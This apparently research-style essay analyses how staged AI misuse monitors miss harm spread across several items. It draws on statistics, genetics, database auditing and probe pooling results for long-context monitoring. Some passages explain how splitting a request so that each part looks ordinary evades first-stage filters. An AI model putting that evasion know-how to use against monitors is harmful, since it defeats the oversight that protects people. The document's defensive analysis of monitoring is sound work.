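*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) shows that the zero holds for every possible outcome, so it is not an average of a few revealing items and a few misleading ones. Each observation rules out half of the ways the case could be harmful and half of the ways it could be harmless, and the two effects cancel exactly.

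A first-stage filter therefore has nothing to rank by. If it escalates 5% of items, it escalates 5% of the items in harmful cases.

The coin example makes half of all cases harmful, which is unrealistic, but a pure interaction can also be rare. Instead of a coin's two sides, there could be 10,000 equally common types of item, each with exactly one partner. A case is harmful when its second item is the partner of its first. The chance that the partner follows is one in 10,000 whatever the first item's type, so reading the first item alone doesn't change the estimated probability of harm. The prevalence is now 0.01%, as in the example of the operator with a million exchanges a day.

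Signals spread across larger groups are harder to detect. If a case has five items and is harmful when an odd number of them have the feature, then any four of the five reveal nothing about whether it is harmful, and a monitor that reads pairs does no better than one that reads single items. Checking every combination also takes a lot of computation. A million exchanges contain about 500 billion pairs, and *RaSE* (Tian and Feng, 2021), a study of statistical screening, puts the computation needed to check all interactions of order d among p variables at the order of pᵈ.

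### Measuring a mixture

Most real cases probably fall between a pure interaction and a set of items that each reveal the harm. *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain* (2025) gives a simple example in which each of two items carries one bit of its own and one of the two inputs to an exclusive-or. Together the items carry three bits, but someone who reads them separately gets only two.

Measuring the combined part by subtraction can understate it. *Quantifying synergistic information using intermediate stochastic variables* (2016) describes this "whole minus sum" method, which takes the information in all the items together and subtracts what each carries alone. For the coin flips this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. But for two identical items that each reveal the harm completely, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the sum counts the shared bit twice. If a case contains one bit of synergy and one bit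 of shared information, the two cancel and the method gives zero.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains why subtraction can't fix this. Splitting information into unique, shared and synergistic parts requires axioms that ordinary information theory does not supply, and researchers have proposed several competing measures. The dispute doesn't affect pure interaction, where neither item carries any information alone. There is no unique or shared information in that case, so whatever the pair carries must be synergy.

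### Conjunction: two uncommon signs

Suppose 50 of a million accounts are harmful. All 50 show sign A in one item and sign B in another. Among the harmless accounts, 1% show A and 1% show B, independently.

| What the reader has found | Harmful accounts | Harmless accounts | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 999,950 | 0.005% |
| Sign A | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Sign B | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
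| Both signs | 50 | 100 | 33% |

Sign A is good evidence, since it raises the chance of harm a hundredfold. But a filter that escalates only items with at least a 1% chance of harm will drop the item with sign A, and later the item with sign B, for all 50 harmful accounts. Its recall is zero, although a reader with both items could have produced a list of 150 accounts, a third of them harmful.

The two signs don't interact. The odds of harm start at about 1 to 20,000, and each sign multiplies them by 100 whether or not the other is present, so one sign raises them to 1 to 200 and both raise them to 1 to 2. Each sign alone carries about 0.00033 bits and the pair about 0.00065, so whole minus sum is roughly zero. The filter misses these cases because it applies its threshold before the evidence from the two signs is combined.

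A lower threshold would help here. At 0.4%, the filter would keep all 50 harmful accounts along with about 19,900 harmless ones, or 2% of the total.

The 33% figure depends heavily on the signs being independent among harmless accounts, but people who ask about one topic often ask about related ones. If 20% of the harmless accounts with sign A also showed sign B, 2,000 harmless accounts would show both, and the chance of harm given both signs would fall from 33% to 2.4%. That is still above the filter's threshold, but the two signs together are much weaker evidence than their separate percentages suggest.

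### Accumulation: twenty-five faint scores

In the third example, an account sends 25 items and a filter scores each one. Scores from harmless accounts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores from harmful accounts have mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation, and all the scores are independent. The operator accepts a false positive rate of 1% per account.

One way to use the scores is to flag an account if any single item looks extreme:

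- An account has 25 chances to cause a false alarm, so each item may have a false positive rate of only 0.04%, since 0.9996²⁵ ≈ 0.99. This puts the threshold at 3.35.
- An item from a harmful account must land 2.85 standard deviations above its own average to exceed that threshold, which happens 0.22% of the time.
- The chance that at least one of the 25 does so is 1 − 0.9978²⁵, or about 5%.

The other way is to add the scores up:

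- For a harmless account the sum averages 0, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5.
- For a harmful account it averages 25 × 0.5 = 12.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations higher.
- A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, and 57% of harmful accounts exceed it.

Adding the scores catches more than ten times as many harmful accounts with the same filter and the same number of false alarms. Each item is much weaker evidence than a sign in the conjunction example, where each sign multiplied the odds of harm by 100. Here, a typical item from a harmful account multiplies the odds by 1.13, and even one at the 3.35 threshold multiplies them by less than five. Together, 25 typical items multiply them by about 23.

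This result also depends on the scores within each account being independent. A chemistry student's scores might all run a little high for the same innocent reason. If the scores within each account have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of their sum rises from 5 to 9.2, and the share of harmful accounts caught at the same false positive rate drops from 57% to 17%.

### What one bit leaves out

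A filter turns each score into one bit, escalate or drop. If the score depends on the item and the bit depends only on the score, then by the data-processing inequality, the bit can't carry more information about harm than the score does. Likewise, nothing a later stage computes from the bit can carry more information about harm than the bit does.

In a cascade, this limit applies only to dropped items, because the second stage reads the escalated ones in full.

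The example of the 25 scores shows how many harmful accounts this can miss. Suppose the filter's threshold is 1.64, so that it escalates 5% of harmless items and 12.6% of items from harmful accounts. Suppose also that the operator, unlike most, records these decisions and flags any account with five or more escalations. This catches 20% of harmful accounts at a false positive rate of 0.7%. Adding the original scores would catch 52% at the same false positive rate. Counting escalations is already the best possible use of the record, since all 25 items are alike in this example.

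The inequality only holds if nothing bypasses the filter. An operator can give later stages another source of evidence by storing information about the dropped items, but what to store depends on the kind of signal. The scores are enough for accumulation, and also for conjunction if the record shows that the account produced two different signs rather than repeating one. For the coin flips, stored harm scores are useless, because even an ideal reader would give every item the same score. The operator would need the items themselves, or at least a record of which ones had the feature.

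### Weak signals that nobody can single out

Adding the scores works well when every item from a harmful account scores high, but badly when only a few items among very many do, because the noise from all the others hides them. Statisticians have worked out precisely how much can still be detected in that case.

It starts with a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and proudly finds that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test the whole collection of tests:

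score = √n × (share of tests significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

The psychologist's score is about −0.4. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would mean that the results as a whole contain some real effect. He called this test the higher criticism.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, compute the same score at every significance level up to a chosen maximum and take the largest score. They had in mind problems such as detecting a biological attack early, when a few reporting units in a region see slightly more of some symptom and no one knows in advance which ones.

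One of their simulations has a million scores, of which 1,000 average 2.04 and the rest average 0, all with a standard deviation of 1. The best place to look for the 1,000 is, surprisingly, at about twice their average. Noise alone puts about 23 scores above 4.07, and the signals raise the count to about 44. At a 1% false positive rate, an analyst who knew to look there would detect the signals about 90% of the time, compared with 39% for adding up all million scores and 17% for looking only at the highest score. With higher criticism, an analyst can find a good place to look without knowing in advance how many signals there are or how strong they are, but has to use a somewhat stricter threshold for declaring a detection.

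The analyst still can't tell which scores come from signals. A score of 2.04 has a 0.8% chance of coming from one. Only about nine of the 1,000 signals have scores high enough that they are more likely to come from a signal than from noise.

The general result concerns n scores of which a share n^(−β) are signals, each raised by √(2r ln n). A larger β means rarer signals, and a larger r means stronger ones. As n grows, some test can detect the signals with near certainty if

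- r > β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Below this boundary, no test does better than guessing. Above it, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test does. Picking out individual signals is harder. A typical signal has odds of about n^(r − β) of being real, which shrink towards zero as n grows if r is less than β. When β is below 3/4 and r is between β − 1/2 and (1 − √(1 − β))², the signals can be detected together but none can be identified, because even the highest score is almost certainly noise.

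An operator should be careful about relying on this theorem, because "as n grows" can mean very large numbers. Donoho and Jin calculate one case on the detectable side of the boundary (β = 0.5, r = 0.05) where the expected excess is only 2.3 even with ten billion scores, while noise alone typically produces a maximum of about 2.5.

The method also needs an accurate model of the noise. In the simulation, the only evidence of a signal is 21 extra high scores in a million, and a filter that gave harmless traffic high scores twice as often as its operator believed would produce the same result. The noise model matters with real data too. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) examines 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients and gives odds of about 1 in 20,000 that noise explains the result, if the noise is normal and independent. When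 Donoho and Jin shuffle the actual data to estimate the noise, the odds are about 1 in 100. They also warn that the basic method can perform poorly when scores are strongly correlated.

Even when higher criticism works, an operator learns only that something in the day's traffic is wrong. That could justify a closer look at all of the traffic, but it doesn't identify which account to suspend.

### Databases that answer one question too many

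Database designers faced the problem of combined signals long before AI developers did. Suppose a personnel database gives total pay for groups but not pay for individuals. A user looks up the total for the ten people in an office, which is 500,000, and then the total for the nine who work full time, which is 452,000. The difference, 48,000, is the tenth person's pay. Each total alone reveals very little about that person's pay to anyone who doesn't know what the colleagues earn, so this is close to a pure interaction.

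Query auditing is the traditional defence. The database keeps a history of the answers it has given and refuses a new question if the answer, together with the old ones, would reveal a protected value. In AI monitoring terms, the auditor is a stateful monitor, because its decision about one question depends on earlier ones that were harmless. It only catches combinations within its unit of analysis. If it keeps a separate history for each user, it will allow two questions that together reveal a protected value when different users ask them.

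Refusing to answer can also reveal information. Suppose someone has learned that the highest salary among three people is 90,000 and then asks for the highest among the first two. If the answer is also 90,000, it is safe to give. A lower answer would show that the third person earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But if the auditor refuses only in that situation, the refusal reveals the same fact.

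### The mosaic theory

Lawyers call the same idea the mosaic theory, which holds that a government may keep a harmless-looking fact secret because an adversary could combine it with others. According to *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010), the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but becomes controversial when a government uses it to argue for withholding information.

Courts have disagreed about how far the argument reaches. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, public interest groups asked the US government for the names of the people it had detained. The government replied that the complete list could help terrorists piece together the course and focus of its investigation, even if a single name would not. A district court rejected this, holding that the mosaic theory applied only to information classified for national defence or foreign policy, and that the exemption for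 law enforcement records required each disclosure to be assessed individually. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to withhold the names under that exemption, with one of the three judges dissenting (*Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2003).

The district court wanted each item judged alone, as a first-stage filter does, and that standard can't detect a combined signal. The government's standard can, but it has no obvious stopping point, since almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. Davis, a scholar of government secrecy, made this objection in an interview with Defense Media Network, arguing that the theory is ambiguous enough for a government to justify withholding whatever it considers dangerous. A later case suggests that the worry is reasonable. According to Sparrow Media's *Judge Rules FBI May Not Unilaterally Invent New FOIA Exemptions*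 (2016), which gives the plaintiffs' side, the FBI wanted to withhold an entire category of records about how it handled information requests. The judge refused, comparing the FBI's proposal to the mosaic doctrine but calling it "far more expansive in scope".

An operator who escalated every item that could be part of something harmful would escalate everything and no longer have a filter. Probabilities set a limit that the legal argument lacks. In the conjunction example, sign A deserves attention because it is a hundred times as common in harmful accounts as in harmless ones, which the operator can check against data. In the coin-flip example, one item alone is not suspicious, even though the pair can be harmful.

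Some of the pieces may also lie outside what the monitor reads. In 1982 a district court accepted a mosaic argument about the total quantities of drugs that the US Congress's physician had dispensed. The lists contained no patients' names, but the court thought that a reader who knew which symptoms particular drugs treat could learn about individual patients' care. The ruling was under appeal when the Department of Justice described it. An AI developer has a similar problem when the other half of a harmful combination comes from a textbook or another company's model, because even a complete record of the developer's own traffic would not include that half.

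### When the order carries the signal

Sometimes the same items are harmful in one order and harmless in another, and it isn't obvious which of the three definitions applies. Suppose a bank receives an address change and a request for a new card from the same customer. For simplicity, assume that the pair is fraudulent whenever the address change comes first and innocent otherwise, and that both orders are equally common.

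The chance of fraud is 50% after reading either item alone, and it is still 50% after reading both together without their dates. This is not a pure interaction between the two items, because the harm depends on a fact that neither of them contains.

Adding a date to each item makes the signal very nearly a pure interaction. A card request dated 3 March means little to a reader who doesn't know when the address changed, but the two dates together show whether the address change came first, which is the sign of fraud. (The interaction isn't quite pure if the bank looks at a fixed month, since an address change on the last day probably came second.) If the bank instead numbers the customer's requests, an item that reads "address change, first of two" reveals the fraud by itself, so it is an ordinary marginal signal that a first-stage filter could catch.

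The definitions hold under this test, but they apply to what each item records, so the same fraud can move from one category to another when the record changes. An operator therefore has some control over the kind of problem it faces. Giving the filter an item's position in a conversation, or the time since the previous item, takes very few extra resources and can turn some combined signals into marginal ones.

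A better formula for combining the scores can't detect a signal that depends on their order. A sum is the same in either order, and so is the higher criticism score, because it sorts its inputs first.

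## Whether combined signals leave a trace in their parts

An operator could reply that pure interactions like the coin flips are a mathematician's invention, and that the parts of a real combination nearly always look at least slightly suspicious. On this view cheap screening is safe after all:

- A combined signal nearly always leaves some marginal signal, or trace, in its parts.
- A sensitive enough first-stage filter can detect that trace.
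- The operator therefore only needs a loose threshold, and the parts will reach the second stage.

Statisticians and geneticists have argued for two decades about whether combined signals leave a trace in their parts, because checking every combination takes a lot of computation in their work too. A geneticist may suspect that some pair among a million markers (places in the genome where people differ) causes a disease in combination. Testing each marker alone takes a million tests, while testing every pair takes about 500 billion. Many researchers therefore screen the markers one at a time and test only pairs of the ones that pass.

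### How much of a product shows in one factor

Suppose an outcome Y depends on two independent variables only through their product:

Y = b × X₁ × X₂ + noise

Screening usually ranks variables by their correlation with the outcome, which is zero when the covariance is zero. Writing E[ ] for an average, the covariance of Y with X₁ is:

cov(Y, X₁) = b × (E[X₁²X₂] − E[X₁X₂] × E[X₁])

= b × E[X₂] × (E[X₁²] − E[X₁]²)

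= b × mean of X₂ × variance of X₁

The second line uses the independence of X₁ and X₂, and the noise drops out because it is unrelated to X₁.

So the trace in one variable depends on the average of its partner. If the partner averages zero, there is no trace, however large b is. The coin-flip example works this way if a present feature counts as +1 and an absent one as −1, because the product is then −1 in exactly the harmful cases.

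If the partner is instead a sign that counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its average is its frequency, so the trace shrinks as the sign becomes rarer but never disappears completely. When two signs each have frequency p and the outcome needs both, their separate effects added together leave a share (1 − p)/(1 + p) of the outcome's variance unexplained. That share is 33% for signs with a frequency of 50%, 82% at 10% and 98% at 1%.

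### A defence of screening one variable at a time

*Two-stage testing for interactions in a high dimensional setting* (Jonker, van Schijndel and Cator, 2024) shows that a first-stage filter can improve detection as well as save computation. One of its simulations has 3,000 markers, which form about 4.5 million pairs. If the first stage keeps markers that pass a test at the 5% level, about 150 useless ones survive by chance, and these form only about 11,000 pairs. With about 400 times fewer tests, the second stage can accept weaker evidence for each pair without raising more false alarms overall. This increases its power, the chance that it detects a real effect.

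To test whether the first stage can find a marker that acts only through an interaction, they also simulated 2,000 people with two markers and an outcome that depended only on the markers' product. As the interaction grew stronger, the result of testing one marker alone moved further from zero. They take this as justification for screening this way.

The formula explains why it worked. Each marker counted how many copies of a genetic variant a person had (0, 1 or 2), and the variant had a frequency of 30%, so the partner averaged 0.6. If Jonker and colleagues had subtracted 0.6 from each marker before multiplying, the partner would have averaged zero and the first stage would have had nothing to find. Whether an outcome "only has an interaction" depends on the coding, because

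X₁X₂ = (X₁ − 0.6)(X₂ − 0.6) + 0.6X₁ + 0.6X₂ − 0.36

and the middle terms are ordinary separate effects. The simulation shows that one common kind of interaction leaves a trace, which is a good deal weaker than showing that interactions in general do.

Jonker and colleagues also report a case where screening fails. In their power simulations, the two-stage search clearly beat testing all pairs when the markers had no separate effects, or had separate effects in the same direction as the interaction. When each marker had a separate effect of −0.5 and the interaction was positive, power dropped for strong interactions, and testing all pairs became the better method. The interacting markers had an average value of 0.4, so in the linear model the trace was proportional to −0.5 + 0.4b. This trace shrinks by four-fifths as the interaction strength b rises from 0 to 1, which made stronger interactions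 harder to find in the first stage.

### Variables that ordinary screening misses

The best-known method of this kind is sure independence screening, which Fan and Lv introduced in 2008. *The Kendall Interaction Filter for Variable Interaction Screening in Ultra High Dimensional Classification Problems* (Anzarmou, Mkhadri and Oualkacha, 2020) describes the method as ranking variables by their individual correlation with the outcome. "Sure" means that the probability of keeping every important variable approaches 1 as the sample grows.

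The guarantee holds only if every important variable has an individual correlation with the outcome above some minimum, so the theorem assumes the trace that the operator hopes to rely on. Tian and Feng note that researchers have recognised since the 2008 paper itself that screening can miss variables that are related to the outcome jointly but not individually.

*Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the outcome is X₁ × X₂ plus noise, and all the variables follow normal distributions with mean zero. Every variable then has zero correlation with the outcome, including X₁ and X₂.

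Their remedy is to square both the variables and the outcome. When X₁ is far from zero in either direction, it multiplies X₂ by a large number and makes the outcome Y more variable, so a large X₁² tends to go with a large Y². If the variables are independent, the covariance with Y² is 2 for X₁² and X₂² and zero for the square of every irrelevant variable. A first stage that ranks variables by how strongly their squares are related to Y² can therefore keep the right ones while still examining each variable separately.

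This approach fails for variables coded +1 and −1, because their squares are always 1 and a constant can't correlate with anything. Fan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the squared variables to vary.

No other transformation would help either, because the coin flips leave no trace of any kind in a single item. In the normal example, by contrast, X₁ is uncorrelated with the outcome but still affects its spread, so there is a trace that ordinary correlation misses. A harm label allows fewer such traces than a numerical outcome does. Because a case is either harmful or harmless, the probability of harm determines both the average and the spread, so an item can't affect the spread without also affecting the average.

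The other option is to score variables together. Anzarmou and colleagues compare how two variables move together within each class with how they move together overall. Their score is highest when two variables always rise together in one of two equally common classes and always move in opposite directions in the other, even if neither variable is informative alone. In a test with 200 observations of 1,000 variables, the two relevant pairs nearly always scored highest, but the method had to score all 499,500 pairs to find them.

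Tian and Feng instead score random groups of variables and keep the variables that appear most often in the best groups. Their guarantee holds only with enough groups that some contain all the variables that matter jointly. With groups of up to ten variables drawn from a million, a particular pair appears together in about one group in 30 billion. Their iterative version favours variables that did well in earlier rounds, which reduces the work considerably but depends on early rounds finding some of the useful variables.

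### How often nature cancels the trace

The first premise doesn't need every combined signal to leave a trace, only nearly every one. For genes, this is probably true.

*An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* uses a disease model in which neither of two genes affects risk alone. Everyone carries two copies of each gene, so each gene has three possible genotypes. The table gives the risk for every combination, where K is the disease rate in the whole population.

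| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 4K |
| Aa | 0 | 2K | 0 |
| aa | 4K | 0 | 0 |

If the variants B and b are equally common, a quarter of people have BB, half have Bb and a quarter have bb. Each row then averages exactly K, so a test of the first gene alone detects no effect.

If the frequency of b falls from 50% to 40%, the shares become 36%, 48% and 16%, and the average risks become 0.64K for AA, 0.96K for Aa and 1.44K for aa. People with aa now have more than twice the risk of people with AA, although the biology hasn't changed. The genetics paper *Epistasis* makes the same point about a pattern that researchers often consider the hardest case. That pattern defeats single-gene tests only when the variants are equally common.

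*Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* reports finding 387 pairs of genetic locations in yeast that jointly affect how active a gene is. A search restricted to locations with individual effects missed 111 of these pairs (29%), though according to the paper, many of the 111 are probably false positives. Only three of the 387 pairs met a strict test for having no individual effects. In all three, offspring with one location from each parent strain had similar gene activity, which differed from that of offspring with both locations from the same strain. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as in the coin flips, and it appeared in under 1% of the pairs found.

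A combination of more than two parts may leave a trace in a smaller combination of those parts. *GAMETES*, a paper on simulating gene interactions, calls an interaction "strict" if no smaller group of its members predicts the outcome, and "nested" if some smaller group also interacts. A search for a nested interaction can start from the smaller group. The disease models with three and four genes in *An omnibus permutation test* have effects that show up in pairs, but a filter that reads single items would miss those too.

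Traces are common but not stable. Since the trace is proportional to the partner's average, it changes when the partner becomes more or less common. Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon (2005), in *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases*, suggest that this partly explains why geneticists often fail to replicate each other's findings. They simulated the same interacting genes in two populations and tested one gene alone in each. When the partner variant was common, the effect generally failed to replicate in the second population in more than 30% of the simulations. Similarly, an AI developer's filter may learn that one kind of item is slightly suspicious because its usual partner is common in the training data, and that clue could disappear when the traffic changes.

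### What thousands of people can reveal

The strength a trace needs for a first stage to detect it depends largely on sample size. Evans, Marchini and colleagues (2006), in *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association*, simulated 51 ways for two genes to affect a trait, with the two together always accounting for 5% of the trait's variation. With 1,500 people and 100,000 markers, testing all 5 billion pairs found the right one about 80% of the time.

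The variance formula gives a rough idea of how well a first stage would perform on such data. Suppose a trait needs two signs together, the pair accounts for 5% of its variation, and each sign is tested alone in 1,500 people. The table shows the approximate chance that both signs pass, treating the two tests as independent.

| Frequency of each sign | Both survive at the 5% level | At the 1% level | At the 0.1% level |
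|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | 70% | 36% |
| 10% | 55% | 27% | 6% |

More data would solve this. With 5,300 people instead of 1,500, two signs that each have a frequency of 10% would both pass the strictest test about 90% of the time.

A looser threshold also helps, though not always enough. Evans and colleagues tried seven first-stage thresholds, the loosest of which let through half the irrelevant markers. They compared a rule that required both genes to pass with one that tested any passing gene with every other marker. Neither rule beat testing all pairs when the genes interacted. For their more unusual models, such as one where the effect requires two different copies of one gene and two identical copies of the other, even the second rule lost power at the loosest threshold.

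These results seem to conflict with the 2024 defence of screening, partly because of the statistics and partly because of the models. Evans and colleagues subtract the first-stage thresholds from each pair's score to account for the selection. Marchini and colleagues, who used the same adjustment a year earlier, call it conservative and still recommend a two-stage search as a useful compromise. Jonker and colleagues avoid the subtraction because they prove that the two stages' results are independent when there is nothing to find. As for the models, the 2024 simulations mostly have partners that leave a trace, while Evans and colleagues include many that leave hardly any.

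A search can also start from one part that is strong by itself. Ionita and Man (2006), in *Optimal two-stage strategy for detecting interacting genes in complex diseases*, found that pairing a strong gene with all the others can greatly outperform requiring both genes to pass the first stage, if the second gene is weak alone but interacts strongly with the first. *Multiple Locus Linkage Analysis of Genomewide Expression in Yeast* reports that picking the best single location and then its best partner was more powerful than searching all pairs. The sequential search needed 6,624 comparisons for each trait instead of more than 5 million. This result supports the operator's argument best, but the method needs at least one part that stands out.

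Researchers sometimes screen far more strictly than any of this would support. Niu, Zhang and Sha (2009), in *Application of seventeen two-locus models in genome-wide association studies by two-stage strategy*, cut 531,689 markers to the best 500 before testing pairs for a link with rheumatoid arthritis. They found one pair, with a corrected p-value of 0.045. Jonker and colleagues applied their own method to 1,451 bladder cancer patients and found nothing at a first-stage threshold of 0.0001. When they loosened it to 0.001, they found one pair, with a corrected p-value of 0.026 and no known biological meaning. Correcting for the two attempts would raise that p-value above 0.05, so the result is weak evidence that the looser threshold recovered a real association.

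### The price of testing every pair

Geneticists can often skip the first stage because computers can test every pair in a reasonable time. In 2005, Marchini and colleagues tested all 45 billion pairs of 300,000 markers in about 33 hours on ten computers. At that speed, the 500 billion pairs from a million markers would take about 15 days. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *BOLT-SSI*, made such searches faster by representing the data as strings of ones and zeros, and screened about 50 billion pairs from 5,123 people. They object to shortcuts that only consider pairs whose markers have effects of their own, because some important interactions "could never be discovered" that way.

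These searches are feasible because each comparison only counts how many people have each combination of two markers. But a monitor has to read text, and running a strong classifier on every pair from a million exchanges would take 500,000 times as many calls as running it on each exchange once.

An operator wouldn't normally need to check all those pairs, because most exchanges have nothing to do with each other, whereas any marker might interact with any other. If the million exchanges came from 40,000 accounts with 25 exchanges each, there would be only 12 million pairs within accounts, or 12 for every exchange. That would still be too many for a classifier that needs a lot of compute, and checking only these pairs would miss combinations spread across accounts.

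### From selecting variables to filtering events

The covariance formula applies to any two quantities, so the problem with partners that average zero also arises in monitoring. The figures on statistical power mostly don't transfer, because a geneticist tests one marker in thousands of people and decides once whether to keep it. A first-stage filter has to decide about an exchange that occurs once, usually without ever learning whether it was part of something harmful.

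If each item in the coin-flip example instead has the feature 60% of the time, the cancellation is no longer exact. A case is then harmful with probability 60% if its first item lacks the feature and 40% if it has it. A study of about 330 labelled cases would detect this difference 95% of the time at the 5% significance level.

Even a filter that used the exact probabilities would do little better than random selection. Suppose it escalates 5% of first items and picks only items without the feature. It would then keep 6.25% of the first items in harmful cases, compared with 5% for random selection. With millions more training examples, the operator could measure this weak clue more precisely, but the clue would be no stronger.

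Correlation is therefore a poor guide to what a filter can catch. In this altered coin-flip example, the feature accounts for 3.8% of the variation in harm. In the earlier conjunction example, with 50 harmful accounts in a million, sign A accounts for only 0.5%. But the feature's absence multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.6, while sign A multiplies them by 100. An operator choosing which items to escalate should much prefer sign A, even though the feature has the stronger correlation with harm.

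The second stages also differ. In genetics, the second stage tests the surviving markers in pairs, whereas a strong classifier that reads one exchange at a time never evaluates the parts of a harmful combination together. Loosening the first-stage threshold therefore doesn't help such a classifier, even if all the parts reach it.

### When someone chooses the parts

Exact cancellation is rare in nature because nothing adjusts the frequencies of variants to defeat a geneticist's test. The three yeast pairs in 387 are therefore good evidence about genes, but they reveal very little about a person who chooses the parts of a harmful request so that each looks ordinary, since that person is looking for the cases that nature seldom produces.

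Such a person also doesn't need exact cancellation. They only need to make each trace too small to push its item over the threshold, which is much easier. They are limited because the parts still have to be useful and an outsider can't normally see the filter's scores. How much protection those limits give is debatable, and the genetic studies can't settle it.

The argument for first-stage screening is strongest for conjunctions. Each sign leaves a trace in its own item, and if the sign is readable, a loose enough threshold catches it, as in the earlier example. A person can make screening less effective by using signs that are common in harmless traffic, but that also weakens the combined evidence, because two ordinary-looking signs can't add up to strong evidence when they don't interact. If each sign appeared in 20% of harmless accounts instead of 1%, one sign would multiply the odds of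 harm by 5 instead of 100, and both together would multiply them by 25 instead of 10,000.

Many weak signs can add up to strong evidence even when each leaves only a faint trace. Ten independent signs that each multiply the odds by 2.5 give about the same total as two that each multiply them by 100. This is a case of accumulation. The first premise still holds because the traces are there, but a filter that reads one item at a time can't do much with them. In the earlier example with 25 scores per account, scores from harmful accounts were only half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold low enough to keep 90% of the items from harmful accounts would also escalate 78% of harmless items, so the filter would remove very little.

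A pure interaction leaves no trace in its individual parts, so loosening the filter's threshold only escalates a larger random sample. If the filter scores the two parts of a case independently, escalating half of all traffic sends both parts to the second stage only 25% of the time. To keep both parts in 90% of cases, the operator would have to escalate about 95% of all traffic.

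## Filters that read a whole conversation

A filter that reads both coin flips as one input can, in principle, escalate the harmful pairs and drop the harmless ones. The input has to contain every part of the combination, because training data cannot make up for a missing part.

A filter has to read enough text at once, but it also has to turn it all into a single score, and some ways of doing this produce a score that doesn't reflect the harm in the text.

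### From many token scores to one

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A probe typically scores each token and then combines the scores, a step that researchers call pooling. Kramár and colleagues compare several pooling rules in their work on Gemini:

- The mean adds up all the scores and divides by the number of tokens.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, and the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight.
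- A moving average updates a running score at every token, as half the old value plus half the new score, and keeps the highest value it reaches.
- A rolling mean averages every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.
- The maximum keeps only the highest single score.

Suppose an ordinary token scores 0. One harmless text of 1,000 tokens contains a single stray score of 6. A second text has a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 5 each, and a third is faintly harmful throughout, with 0.5 on every token. The last column puts the harmful passage into a text of 100,000 tokens. (For attention, each token's weight here is e raised to the power of its score.)

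| Pooling rule | One stray token | Harmful passage | Faint harm throughout | Harmful passage, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Attention | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Moving average | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Rolling mean | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The mean is the only rule that ranks the faintly harmful text first, but the harmful passage in the long text barely raises it. Attention still picks out the passage at 1,000 tokens, but at 100,000 there are so many ordinary tokens that they outweigh it, even though each has little weight. The maximum ranks the harmless text with the stray token above the harmful passage. The rolling mean separates those two best, but it doesn't separate faint harm from a stray token.

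Token scores differ from the item scores in the earlier examples because the model's activations at each token reflect all the text before it. The probe's score at the second coin flip can therefore depend on the first, provided the activations encode how the two fit together. Pooling then only has to preserve the score at the one place where the combination shows. If the activations don't encode the combination, each score depends on its own item alone, and no threshold on the sum or the maximum can separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones.

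### Short training texts and million-token inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then tested them on coding inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the attacks by inserting a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary inputs | False alarms, very long ordinary inputs |
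|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Maximum, on a probe trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling mean with attention (the selected probe) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes work on short inputs but miss nearly every attack in long ones, as in the invented example. According to the paper's text, the attention probe raises too many alarms on long inputs, but the paper's results show that it raised no false alarms and missed 88% of attacks.

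Using the maximum token score has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a stray high score. If harmless tokens' scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would typically be about 3.2 among 1,000 tokens and 4.9 among a million. A threshold that suits short inputs would therefore flag too many harmless long ones.

The rolling-mean design largely avoids both problems. Training on long inputs does too, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, found a design that also did well, missing 4.8% of long attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

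In each of these long attacks, the harmful request is in one place. The test therefore shows that better pooling can find a concentrated signal in a very long text, but not whether it can find harm spread thinly throughout. The closest evidence comes from conversations that turn malicious over several turns, which Kramár and colleagues paired with harmless security conversations of similar structure.

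| Monitor | Malicious conversations missed | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 5% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 36% | 3% |
| Selected probe | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% |

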